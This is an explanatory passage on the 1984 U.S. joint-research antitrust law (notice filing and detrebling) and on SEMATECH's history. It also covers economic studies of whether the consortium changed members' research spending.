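Filing is voluntary, but a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to qualify for detrebling. Any member can file for the group within 90 days after the partners sign a written agreement. The notice must identify the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The administration's first bill would also have required the notice to include the venture's scope and duration and any side agreements between the partners, but Congress dropped those requirements.

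One of the agencies then has 30 days to publish a summary in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must show the companies the summary first. They can withdraw their filing if they think the summary reveals too much, but then they don't get the protection. The rest of the filing stays confidential. Protection starts on the day of publication, or after the 30 days if the agency is late.

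A venture that changes its membership has another 90 days to report the change. If it fails to report a new member, all the members lose their protection, not just the newcomer. New lines of research may also need a new notice. The notice can describe the research in general terms, but Wright recounts that the conference report gave research "to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example of a description that would fail. Minor mistakes made in good faith don't matter.

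Morron thought that even this much disclosure would discourage companies from filing. The members' names alone might reveal to competitors what the members were working on, and publication might attract lawsuits. A company with a valuable secret and a small legal risk could sensibly decide not to file.

For everyone else, publication makes detrebling defensible because an announced venture is easier to watch than a secret cartel. But the Federal Register shows only who is cooperating and on what general subject. If the automakers had filed such a notice in 1955, it would have named the companies and mentioned pollution controls, but it would not have had to disclose an agreement on when to install them.

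### Damages with and without a notice

The Act replaces treble damages with actual damages, interest and the cost of the suit, including a reasonable attorney's fee. This limit applies only if the plaintiff's claim results from conduct within the scope of the notice and the plaintiff sues after the notice takes effect. A plaintiff who sues the day before publication can still seek treble damages. The limit also applies to state attorneys general who sue on behalf of residents, and to claims under similar state laws.

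Suppose a court finds that the five battery makers' research venture unreasonably shut out a supplier and cost it $10 million. The loss occurred four years before the judgment, simple interest is 10 percent a year, and the supplier spent $2 million on lawyers. Courts have some discretion to add interest to treble damages, but this one does not.

| | No notice filed | Notice filed |
|---|---|---|
| Proven harm | $10 million | $10 million |
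| Added by trebling | $20 million | None |
| Interest before judgment | None | $4 million |
| Supplier's legal costs | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total award | $32 million | $16 million |
| Most that any one defendant might pay | $32 million | $16 million |
| Each defendant's share if they split it evenly | $6.4 million | $3.2 million |

In this example, the notice cuts the award by half rather than by two-thirds, mainly because of the interest. The administration's bill would have counted interest only from when the plaintiff sued. Congress moved the start back to the date of the earliest injury the plaintiff can prove, which makes old violations more expensive. A judge may reduce the interest if it would be unjust.

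The Act kept joint and several liability, so the supplier can still collect all its damages from the richest partner. In the earlier example of a joint laboratory, four years of interest at the same rate would raise a cautious firm's expected loss under detrebling from $11 million to $13 million, still well below the $20 million it hoped to gain.

If the battery makers had caused the $10 million of harm by using their meetings to fix prices, the notice would not help them. They would owe $32 million, the per se rule would apply, and they could face prosecution.

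The rules on legal fees apply whether or not the venture has filed a notice. A winning plaintiff recovers its fees, as under the Clayton Act, but a winning defendant recovers them only if the plaintiff's claim, or its conduct of the case, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". Congress took this standard from employment discrimination cases because it did not want to deter plaintiffs with honest but unsuccessful claims. A careless plaintiff could still owe a large sum, since a venture has several members. If each of the five battery makers spends $1 million on its defense, a supplier with a baseless claim might owe $5 million.

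### What the Act left in place

The Act does not give any venture immunity from antitrust law. Representative Peter Rodino told the House during the final debate, "We are creating no exemptions for anticompetitive behavior." The Justice Department can still sue or prosecute, the Federal Trade Commission can still bring a case, and courts can still order a venture to stop particular conduct. Members who violate such an order lose the limit on damages for that conduct.

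Filing a notice does not amount to government approval. Representative Carlos Moorhead called the agencies' role "purely ministerial." They receive the notice and publish a summary. Nobody can use the agencies' handling of a notice as evidence that the venture is lawful or unlawful. A judge decides whether the Act applies, and only if somebody sues.

Companies that wanted the government's opinion still had to request a business review letter, and some did so even after filing a notice. MCC, the computer research venture formed in 1982, waited until March 1985 for the Justice Department to say it would not challenge MCC's research programs. The department also cleared a venture among the only four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps. An outside contractor was to run the research. The companies' representatives on the board could have no responsibility for prices or marketing, and they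 had to keep records of their meetings and telephone calls. In some ways these reviews were stricter than the Act. The department considered markets for present and future products as well as for research, and a deputy suggested as a rule of thumb that a venture was legal if the partners could lawfully have merged.

Private suits also remained possible, and a company may care more about delaying a rival's laboratory than about winning damages. Chrysler had sued to stop General Motors and Toyota from building small cars together, then dropped the case one day before announcing a similar venture with Mitsubishi. The Act would not have covered the General Motors-Toyota venture, because it was a production venture.

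Congress set no conditions on nationality or location in 1984. The Act adopts the Clayton Act's definition of a "person", which includes companies organized under foreign law. Hitachi could have joined an American venture and received the same protection as its partners, and the venture's laboratory could have been in Japan. This is surprising because Moorhead described the bill's overriding purpose as helping American companies compete internationally. Congress added both kinds of condition in 1993, when it extended the Act to joint production. In 2004 it extended the Act again, to organizations that set technical standards.

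### Whether the Act was symbolic

The Act's sponsors called it a clarification of existing law, which fairly describes the rule of reason clause. Morron thought it highly unlikely that courts would start applying the per se rule to research ventures in the political climate of the time. Wright agreed that the Act had largely codified existing doctrine and doubted that this would do much for national research. Wright observed, however, that detrebling changed the law.

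Supporters such as Senator Biden replied that the law was meant to provide certainty. Charles Herz, the National Science Foundation's general counsel, compared it to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which dealt with patents on inventions from federally funded research. He said that Bayh-Dole had changed law and practice at his agency "very little, if at all", yet businesspeople who had been sure that the government always took contractors' patents suddenly became willing to deal with it. This was one official's impression, but it shows how a law that mostly restates existing practice might still have an effect.

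The Act still left much of the law uncertain, which weakens this reply. The rule of reason remained hard to predict. Courts now also had to define research markets, and they had no agreed way to measure a company's share of one. Spending, the obvious measure, is unreliable because two laboratories with the same budget can differ greatly in what they produce. The conference report left judges to work out further rules as cases arose, and by early 1986 Wright could find no reported case under the Act. Companies could be more confident about how much they might have to pay in damages than about whether their venture was legal, though greater certainty about damages was still a real improvement for a manager worried about a ruinous award.

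Morron worried more that the Act would protect the wrong companies. Rule of reason cases are expensive, so some injured plaintiffs would not sue, and rivals might present ordinary collusion as research. Detrebling could also make a violation profitable. If the battery makers gained $20 million by shutting out their supplier, they would keep $4 million after paying the $16 million award, less their own legal costs. The exclusions reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a plaintiff may have to litigate whether the conduct was research.

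Morron also objected that an agreement is just as illegal when a court needs a long inquiry to condemn it, so the penalty should be the same. Baxter's case for detrebling assumed that courts would sometimes condemn ventures that were good for competition. If courts often make that mistake, treble damages punish useful research, but if they rarely do, detrebling mostly benefits companies that broke the law. With almost no cases to study, nobody in 1984 could say how often courts would make it.

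Economists who specialized in industrial competition expected little from the Act. In a 1985 survey that Wright cites, 85 percent of respondents predicted that it would increase joint research, but the most common prediction was a negligible increase. Forty-six percent expected it to worsen American firms' competitive performance by making it easier for them to fix prices and break the law in other ways.

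## 1987-2015: how SEMATECH was built, what it did and how it changed

The 1984 Act made joint research less risky, but American chipmakers kept losing ground to Japan. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for a federal advisory council, put the share of world sales held by American firms that sold chips on the open market at 57 percent in 1981 and 43 percent in 1986. These firms lost an estimated $2 billion in the slump of 1985 and 1986. Japanese firms also lost heavily, but they priced aggressively, kept their factories busy and gained market share. In 1987 a group of American chipmakers founded SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve how they made chips, and Congress agreed to pay about half the cost.

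### From a market problem to a defense problem

The Reagan administration at first opposed a consortium of industry and government, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, wanted one. It gained a powerful ally in February 1987, when the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a report on the military's dependence on foreign chips. Norman Augustine, president of the weapons maker Martin Marietta, led the task force that wrote the report.

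The task force concluded that the American military would soon depend on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips, which it considered unacceptable. It reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to defeat larger armies, and that this technology depended on electronics more than anything else. Electronics depended on semiconductors, and a country could lead in semiconductors only by making them competitively in high volume. Commercial customers paid for that volume, and American firms were losing them.

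The need for volume turned a market problem into a military one, because the Pentagon bought less than 10 percent of the world's chips by value and about 3 percent by number, far too few to sustain an industry. Webre (1987), in *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech*, an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, pointed out that paying for its own factory would be of little use to the Pentagon for later generations of chips if the country lost the ability to use the technology. On this view, the Pentagon had to support the commercial industry to protect its own supply.

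The evidence of present danger was weaker. The board's chairman described current dependence as modest but warned about the trend. Tech Monitor reported from the findings that 171 of 195 custom chips used by the National Security Agency needed ceramic packages from Kyocera, a Japanese company. The task force declined to put most of the blame on Japanese trade practices. Japanese chipmakers had spent about 35 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with about 20 percent for American firms that sold chips on the open market.

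Augustine and Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel who spoke for the trade association, appeared before a Senate subcommittee on March 3, 1987, according to the witness list in the U.S. Senate's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987). That month, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* criticized the alliance. It accepted that the military was too dependent on imports but argued that the Pentagon was the wrong agency to rescue the industry.

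Webre also doubted that the military would gain much directly, and expected any such benefit to be "long-term and incidental". Webre considered the economic case for public money stronger. American chipmakers put only 10 to 15 percent of their research spending into manufacturing technology, partly because spillovers discouraged them from investing more. That argument would hold even if American firms were beating their Japanese competitors. The defense argument was better suited to persuading Congress, but there was no obvious limit to the industries it could justify funding, since the military buys a small share of the output of many commercial industries.

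### Members, money and rules

The Defense Science Board had proposed an institute that would sell some of the chips it made. The companies' plan dropped commercial production, which the 1984 Act did not protect. Webre notes that supporters then argued that the Act covered SEMATECH, so it needed no antitrust exemption of its own. SEMATECH filed its notice in the spring of 1988, and the Justice Department published a summary that May.

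SEMATECH's rules closely matched the Act's exclusions. Its charter barred it from selling chips, and its by-laws barred members from using it to consider one another's product development, marketing or prices. Members could still do any research on their own. Webre still saw a risk of collusion, for instance if members kept outsiders from using the results or set technical standards that made competitors' equipment incompatible.

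The fourteen original members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Thirteen joined in 1987 and the last in 1988, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*. Some sold chips on the open market, while others, such as IBM and AT&T, made them mostly for their own products. Together they had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity.

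The federal money came through the defense budget. In December 1987 Congress authorized the Secretary of Defense to make grants to SEMATECH, which lawmakers expected to total $100 million a year for five years. The Secretary assigned the task to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research with possible military uses. Members had to supply at least half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Texas, its state university and the city of Austin offered a further $68 million in money and services to attract the headquarters.

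Congress wanted the companies to run the program and limited the Pentagon's power to change it. DARPA officials attended board meetings, but DARPA was not a member. DARPA still had leverage at the start. It thought the first operating plan was too vague, and it released the 1988 money that May only after SEMATECH promised a detailed plan and agreed to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research.

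Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The effect depended on the size of the company:

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | 5 percent |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1 percent |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | 1 percent |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5 percent |

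An early version of the plan capped any one private source at 15 percent of total funding so that no company could dominate. Without the compulsory dues, Irwin and Klenow (1996) observe in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, members would be tempted to pay almost nothing and use what the others had paid for. Members also lent engineers, and about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin were on loan, for between six months and two and a half years.

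Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH, and a poster at headquarters warned staff that "Loose Lips Sink Chips." SEMATECH turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow identify it as Hitachi's American subsidiary, but Flamm and Wang identify it as NEC, which had a factory in the United States. The 1984 Act did not require the ownership rule, and the rule fitted the defense argument poorly. The Defense Science Board wanted production and expertise to stay in the country, but the rule excluded Japanese companies that made chips in the United States, while American members could use SEMATECH's technology in any overseas plant that was at least 51 percent American-owned.

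### From shared processes to better suppliers

A chip factory builds hundreds of chips at once on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. Workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch away the exposed areas and bombard the silicon beneath with atoms that change how it conducts. They may repeat the coating, projecting and etching twenty times, and each layer must line up with the ones below. One speck of dust can ruin a chip, and workers can't identify the faulty chips until near the end of the process.

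Profit therefore depends on yield, the percentage of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $1,000 to process and holds 100 chips. At a yield of 15 percent, which is typical of early production, each working chip costs about $67. At 80 percent, which an experienced factory can reach, it costs $12.50. A company that learns to raise its yield faster than its competitors can sell an identical chip for less.

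To address this problem, SEMATECH's founders planned to build a complete production line in Austin, develop better methods on it and use those methods in their own factories. They planned to spend more than 80 percent of the budget in-house. To start quickly, they copied two existing lines. IBM contributed its process for a 4-megabit DRAM, and AT&T its process for a smaller but faster kind of memory chip. Observers thought this would put SEMATECH six months to a year ahead of the American firms that sold chips on the open market.

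Getting members to share what they were planning next was much harder. A chipmaker's manufacturing process is a large part of its advantage over competitors, so the company with the best process has the most to lose by sharing it with the others. IBM was already testing 16-megabit chips in its laboratory when it gave SEMATECH the 4-megabit process. The members also made different products and needed different things from a production line. Some industry experts asked why SEMATECH should spend a year reproducing technology that leading American companies already had.

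Members had much less to lose by improving the machines they bought. A toolmaker sells to every chipmaker, so a better etching machine would eventually reach competitors anyway, and each member could keep secret how it used the machine. Cooperation on equipment also removed the waste of each chipmaker testing new machines separately before trusting them on a production line. Under SEMATECH's plan, members would agree on what a machine had to do, the supplier would build a prototype, and engineers would test it in Austin and share the results. A machine that passed could go straight into any member's factory.

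*Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives a different reason for the change of program. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened to put those suppliers out of business. SEMATECH then moved money from manufacturing methods to equipment. GAO does not mention any refusal to share processes, and it reports that members exchanged a good deal of information about manufacturing. Both explanations are probably right, because the suppliers' weakness made the change urgent and the limits on sharing made equipment easier to agree on.

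SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, according to a press report that Irwin and Klenow cite. Outside research made up about 48 percent of the 1991 budget, according to GAO. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of the capacity of its Austin factory, and GAO thought a cheaper building designed for testing individual machines might have served as well. GAO argued that a study of the suppliers at the outset would have shown the need sooner.

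SEMATECH also stopped work on testing, assembly and packaging. Its program therefore no longer covered the one example of foreign dependence that had attracted attention in 1987, the National Security Agency's reliance on Kyocera's packages. The decision may have been sensible for the industry, but it shows that the program only loosely followed the military argument for SEMATECH.

Some of the new effort cost little money. In 1990 the members adopted guidelines for working with suppliers, whom they had traditionally kept at a distance. Members were to share plans, tell toolmakers how their machines performed in daily use and support product development. Executives at 23 of the 26 suppliers GAO interviewed said relations with SEMATECH's members had improved. Members also found that they had been guarding many of the same secrets and struggling with the same problems.

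### The stepper that too few companies bought

The hardest supplier problem concerned steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto a wafer. A stepper exposes a few chips, moves the wafer a precise distance and exposes the next few, until it has covered the wafer. The stepper largely determines how fine the lines on a chip can be. GCA, a Massachusetts company, introduced the first commercially successful stepper in 1978. It dominated the business until the mid-1980s, when Nikon and Canon, which Japan's VLSI Project had helped, overtook it. The conglomerate General Signal bought GCA in 1988.

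In 1989, SEMATECH planned to upgrade American optical steppers to print lines half a micron wide (a micron is a millionth of a meter). It would use a light-sensitive coating from IBM, the only American-made one that then worked at that width. A new generation of lithography machines had usually taken about five years to go from conception to full production, but SEMATECH allowed one year to build improved prototypes and another to test them. It also wanted machines to run about 500 hours between failures.

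GCA was one of the main recipients of this support. SEMATECH paid for development, bought GCA's steppers and had engineers test them in Austin. The improved machines could print the required lines, but GCA could not win enough orders. Chipmakers had built their production lines around Japanese steppers and trained their staff on them. Switching would take months of adjustment and could lower yields, and buyers could not be sure GCA would stay in business to service the machines. General Signal closed GCA in 1993.

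GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) had already reported that two SEMATECH projects with major American suppliers were behind schedule, and GAO thought it unclear whether those companies would sell enough equipment to compete in the world market. Joint research can improve a machine and prove that it works without guaranteeing sales. SEMATECH's members had agreed to help develop GCA's steppers but not to buy them, and each had good reasons to let another company take the risk of buying first.

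### Line widths, departures and complaints

SEMATECH measured its progress mainly by the width of the lines it could produce. Narrower lines allow more circuits to fit on a chip, and each target width corresponded to a generation of memory chip.

| Line width | Memory chip | SEMATECH's 1989 target | When Mayer expected leading firms to start factory production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 micron | 4-megabit DRAM | 1989 | Already under way |
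| 0.5 micron | 16-megabit DRAM | 1990 | By 1991 |
| 0.35 micron | 64-megabit DRAM | 1993 | 1993 |

In 1992 GAO found that SEMATECH appeared to be on schedule to demonstrate state-of-the-art production with only American equipment by the end of that year. Early in 1993 SEMATECH announced that it had produced 0.35-micron circuits using only American equipment. Private forecasters quoted by Mayer thought that, without SEMATECH, most American firms selling on the open market would not be comfortable with 0.35 micron until 1996. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced a panel discussion in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*, later said the consortium had met its technology goals.

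SEMATECH did not meet its original commercial goal of restoring American leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected parity with Japan in equipment, but reported an independent research firm's view that Japanese factories would still have higher yields and so lower costs. SEMATECH's Austin line processed hundreds of wafers a day, while IBM's 4-megabit factory processed thousands, so a demonstration in Austin could not prove that members would make money at the same line width. GAO considered the goal unrealistic for a budget of $200 million a year.

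Some members disliked the new program. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. Press reports in 1994 indicated that AT&T had reserved the right to leave after the required two years' notice. According to Irwin and Klenow, all the companies that left complained that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced manufacturing processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Micron's departure was awkward because SEMATECH had been created in response to the loss of the memory business, and Micron was one of only two American firms still selling DRAMs on the open market in 1986.

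Smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, complained that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more, and they doubted they would have much influence if they joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most cited the $1 million minimum dues as the main obstacle to joining, and their companies had generally received slight benefits at best. Even so, half of them thought SEMATECH was helping the American industry at least moderately.

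They objected most to a rule that made suppliers wait a year before selling nonmembers any equipment developed with SEMATECH's help. Taxpayers had paid for about half of that help, yet the rule put some American chipmakers at a disadvantage. Suppliers hated the rule too, because they lost customers. The 1984 Act may not have protected it, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict a member's marketing of a product, and the suppliers belonged to SEMATECH through their own association.

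Without the restriction, companies could get the same machines at the same time without paying dues, so they would have little reason to join. But the government was funding SEMATECH to spread better technology through the industry, and any delay worked against that goal. In 1991 SEMATECH adopted a weaker rule that let members order and receive new equipment first, giving them a lead of perhaps six to nine months. It also gave up its exclusive two-year license on research results. Critics remained unimpressed, and Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) called SEMATECH's record "a warning rather than a blueprint" while its supporters were asking for five more years of federal money.

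### The end of federal money and the arrival of foreign firms

Nobody had decided in advance when the subsidy should stop. In 1992 DARPA proposed replacing it with competitive funding for individual projects, while congressional committees recommended another $100 million. SEMATECH officials suggested that the government keep paying until one of the largest members withdrew because it saw too little benefit. That would have let a private company decide when public support was no longer justified. Congress renewed the funding.

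In 1994 SEMATECH's board decided to decline federal funding after fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy 1980-2025* (2025). Irwin and Klenow cite reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that a successful SEMATECH would support itself after ten years, so the decision may have been less of a sacrifice than it looked. Members afterwards paid more than they had before, which suggests that they found the work worthwhile, but also that they may not have needed the subsidy for so long.

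In 1995, as its federal money was running out, SEMATECH decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for 300-millimeter (12-inch) wafers. Chipmakers everywhere would need new machines for the larger wafers, and suppliers could not afford to build a different version for each country. In 1998 SEMATECH set up a subsidiary, International SEMATECH, for the growing number of joint projects, and the two soon merged under that name. The combined organization had eight American members and five foreign ones, from Europe, South Korea and Taiwan.

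One defense of the original rule is that sharing American research with Japanese firms when they were ahead and gaining might have wiped out any advantage the research brought. By the mid-1990s the American industry had recovered, for reasons that went well beyond SEMATECH, and could share research with less risk.

But SEMATECH had never been able to keep its benefits entirely within the United States. Webre warned in 1987 that the results would spread abroad through equipment sales, journals, departing engineers and members' foreign factories. In 1989 at least five members already had joint arrangements with Japanese firms. Mayer (1990), in *SEMATECH 1990*, acknowledged that the direct economic benefits could not be confined to the United States. By 1992 IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens, Texas Instruments was doing so with Hitachi, and Micron had a supply agreement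 with NEC. Japan bought 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 1991, so American toolmakers would have struggled to prosper without selling to the Japanese chipmakers that SEMATECH was meant to help American firms beat.

The two national goals therefore conflicted, because suppliers needed foreign customers to survive, while keeping technology from Japan required limits on what they could sell. When the goals conflicted, SEMATECH gave up on keeping technology from Japan, starting with the sales rule in 1991. Its experience supports the case for a strong domestic supplier industry better than the case for excluding foreign firms. The exclusion may have been needed mainly to win public money, since Mayer writes that federal support was premised on the benefits going mostly to American-owned companies.

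New York State, which was building a semiconductor research center at the University at Albany, later helped pay for SEMATECH's work. The state's money attracted SEMATECH to open a program there in the early 2000s, and it later moved its headquarters there from Austin. At SEMATECH's 25th anniversary, its members and partners made about half of the world's chips, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*. Intel and Samsung then withdrew, and in 2015 the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute absorbed what was left of SEMATECH.

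## 1992-2003: did SEMATECH work?

By 1993 American firms were again selling more chips worldwide than Japanese firms, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. But the best-known economic study of SEMATECH concluded that its members had cut their spending on research. In theory, such a cut can be good or bad news, depending on why the members made it.

### When cooperation increases research

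*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two competing firms that first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's cost of making each unit, and the spillover rate, β, is the share of that reduction that its rival also gets. If β is 0.2, research that cuts a firm's own unit cost by $10 also cuts its rival's by $2.

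Suppose that nobody would buy the product at $200, that the price falls by $1 for each extra unit the firms sell, and that a unit costs $100 to make before any research. Cutting its own unit cost by x dollars costs a firm x² dollars, so each further cut is more expensive than the last. (In the model's notation, the demand slope is 1 and the research cost parameter is 2.) The most profitable amount of research for each firm is then:

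- if each firm decides alone, x = 100(2 − β) / [9 − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- if they decide together, x = 100(1 + β) / [9 − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas give the same answer when β is one half. Cooperation increases research when β is higher than that and reduces it when β is lower.

| | β = 0.2, deciding alone | β = 0.2, deciding together | β = 0.8, deciding alone | β = 0.8, deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
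| Cost cut from each firm's own research | $26.3 | $15.9 | $17.5 | $31.3 |
| Total cut in unit cost, with spillovers | $31.6 | $19.0 | $31.6 | $56.3 |
| Each firm's research spending | $693 | $252 | $308 | $977 |
| Price | $112.3 | $120.6 | $112.3 | $95.8 |
| Each firm's profit | $1,231 | $1,323 | $1,616 | $1,736 |

One firm's research lowers the other's costs through spillovers, but it also makes the first firm a stronger competitor. If a firm does enough research to cut its own unit cost by another $3, its rival sells 0.6 units less when the spillover rate β is 0.2 and 0.6 units more when β is 0.8. A firm deciding alone ignores this effect. Partners maximizing joint profit take it into account, so they do less research when it mostly hurts the other partner and more when it mostly helps.

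Cooperation raises profits in both cases, even though customers pay more in one and less in the other. So members' enthusiasm for a joint venture is poor evidence that it increases research or benefits anyone else.

The firms in this example still compete when they sell. If they also agreed on output, at β = 0.8 each would do even more research, cutting its unit cost by $37.8, because they would keep more of the gains. But the price would be about $116, higher than if they had not cooperated at all. This supports the 1984 Act's distinction between research and output. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin thought their findings fitted the permissive American and European rules on joint research.

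Their original article also ranked the arrangements for low spillovers, but a reversed inequality made the order wrong. In a correction with the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) concluded that when β is 0.4 or less, research comes closest to the socially efficient level if the firms don't cooperate at all, though it falls short of that level under every arrangement they considered.

The correction also discusses what determines the spillover rate. Basic research tends to spill over more than the development of a specific product, and results are easier to use when competing products are standardized. DRAMs were highly standardized, and the toolmakers SEMATECH supported sold to every chipmaker, so its equipment research probably had high spillovers.

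Partners can also raise the rate themselves by pooling their results. If the two firms in the example shared everything (β = 1) and agreed on how much research to do, each would do enough to cut unit costs by $40, and because each would also benefit from the other's research, unit costs would fall by $80. If they shared everything but each chose its own contribution, unit costs would fall by only $28.6, less than if they kept most of their results to themselves (β = 0.2). This is a good argument for compulsory dues like SEMATECH's.

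The model leaves out duplication, however. The two firms' discoveries always add up, whereas real competitors often pay separately to learn the same thing.

### Did members spend less?

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons for chipmakers to join SEMATECH. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, members promise one another to pay for research with high spillovers, which each would otherwise leave to others. Their total research spending should then rise, but by no more than their dues of about 1 percent of sales, or roughly $100 million a year combined. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members do research once, together, that each would have done separately, so they spend less but learn just as much.

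The possible savings are large because SEMATECH pooled so many contributions. Suppose fourteen equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches the total. SEMATECH's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If each SEMATECH dollar replaces 10 cents of a member's own research, that member can cut its own spending by 2.8 percent of sales. Its total research spending, including dues, falls by 1.8 percent of sales.

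Irwin and Klenow tested this with Compustat, a database of company accounts. Their sample covered 71 companies whose main business was semiconductors, with annual figures from 1970 to 1993. It included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The other 65 companies were the comparison group.

Members' research spending averaged 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterward. Nonmembers' rose much faster, from 7.4 percent to 11.3 percent. That could simply mean that the mix of nonmembers had changed, for instance if new companies that did a lot of research had replaced older ones that did less. To allow for this, Irwin and Klenow estimated the following regression:

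research / sales = δ₁ × (SEMATECH member that year) + δ₂ × (last year's research / sales) + company, year and age effects + error

The company effects remove lasting differences between companies, and the year effects remove anything that affected the whole industry at once, such as a recession. The age effects account for young companies that have begun research but don't yet have many sales. The remaining difference associated with membership is δ₁.

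The published estimates of δ₁, the effect of SEMATECH membership on research spending as a share of sales, were between −1.0 and −1.3 percentage points for the whole period and about −1.8 for the years from 1980. Irwin and Klenow used 1.4 points as a typical figure. The six members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion on research. On this estimate, they would have spent about $300 million more without SEMATECH, a 9 percent cut in the whole sample's research spending.

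Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen current and former members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Only five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less.

The $300 million figure, which became the standard summary of the study, is much less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data to repeat the analysis and found two errors in the published table: the results for research as a share of sales were swapped with those for research as a share of assets, and a decimal point was misplaced. With both errors corrected, the full-period estimate for research as a share of sales was almost exactly zero when every company counted equally, and −1.5 points when companies with more assets counted for more. Flamm and Wang also could not reproduce most of the published margins of error.

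The comparison group was also odd. Of the 71 companies, 12 were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors, and 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors. One of the companies counted as American was Kyocera, the Japanese supplier of the ceramic packages that had worried the Defense Science Board. Only 11 firms, including all six SEMATECH members, made a broad range of chips.

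Flamm and Wang tried narrower comparison groups, and then added 46 companies and five more years of data. Their estimates of the immediate effect of membership, in percentage points of sales, varied a great deal:

| Companies compared | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, corrected | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad chipmakers only | −0.21 | −1.29 |
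| Broad and specialized chipmakers | −0.68 | −1.52 |
| The same, plus chip designers without factories | 0.07 | −1.21 |
| Broad chipmakers only, data to 1998 | 1.24 | −2.28 |
| Broad and specialized chipmakers, data to 1998 | −3.96 | −2.25 |
| The same, plus chip designers without factories, data to 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

The estimates that give more weight to large companies are all negative, and several are statistically significant. The others range from a clear increase to an implausibly large cut. Including the previous year's spending in the regression also biases the results when the data cover few years, and Irwin and Klenow had only six years of SEMATECH membership. When Flamm and Wang used a method that avoids this bias, the margins of error were usually too wide to rule out the possibility that SEMATECH had no effect.

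Flamm and Wang still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That seems the fairest reading, since the regressions tend to support it and so do the members' own answers. The size of the reduction is unknown.

### Whether lower spending undermines the case for the subsidy

Irwin and Klenow concluded from the cut that if SEMATECH saved its members money by avoiding duplication, they had good reason to fund it themselves. Only the commitment hypothesis would justify a subsidy, because under that hypothesis each company would be tempted to stay out and let others pay for research that benefits everyone. Klenow told Reason magazine, in *No Thanks For Sharing*, that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it." In their academic article, he and Irwin more cautiously describe their results as a small step toward estimating SEMATECH's value to society,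 which would require much more evidence about its effects on customers and other firms.

Flamm and Wang argue that a fall in spending can't show which hypothesis is right. Firms that set their research levels jointly will reduce them if spillovers are low, as in the example with β = 0.2. Such a cut is bad for customers, but a regression couldn't distinguish it from a cut that only eliminated waste. SEMATECH's rules make the harmful explanation less likely, because they set a minimum contribution and left members free to do as much of their own research as they liked.

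Sharing can also increase research spending. Suppose two chipmakers each have a $30 million project that would bring in $80 million but first requires $60 million of preliminary work. Alone, each would spend $90 million to earn $80 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $60 million in total and makes a profit, and $120 million of research takes place instead of none. Irwin and Klenow's prediction that sharing lowers spending assumes that SEMATECH's research replaced members' own work. They acknowledged that the analysis is more complicated if the joint research made members' own projects more worthwhile.

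Two further objections concern the economics of subsidies. Savings from shared research make the industry more profitable, which may attract new companies that do their own research. And as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, even an inventor with a perfect patent usually can't charge each customer the full value of the invention. Some worthwhile research is therefore unprofitable even without spillovers, so a subsidy might be justified.

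These objections show that Irwin and Klenow were too quick to rule out a good reason for the subsidy, but the objections don't supply one. Supporters of public funding had argued that companies were underinvesting in manufacturing research because competitors would benefit from it. If federal money had solved that problem, members' total spending might well have risen, and there is little sign that it did. Flamm and Wang are certain only that many members valued SEMATECH, since they kept paying after the subsidy ended, but that is not evidence that it needed public money.

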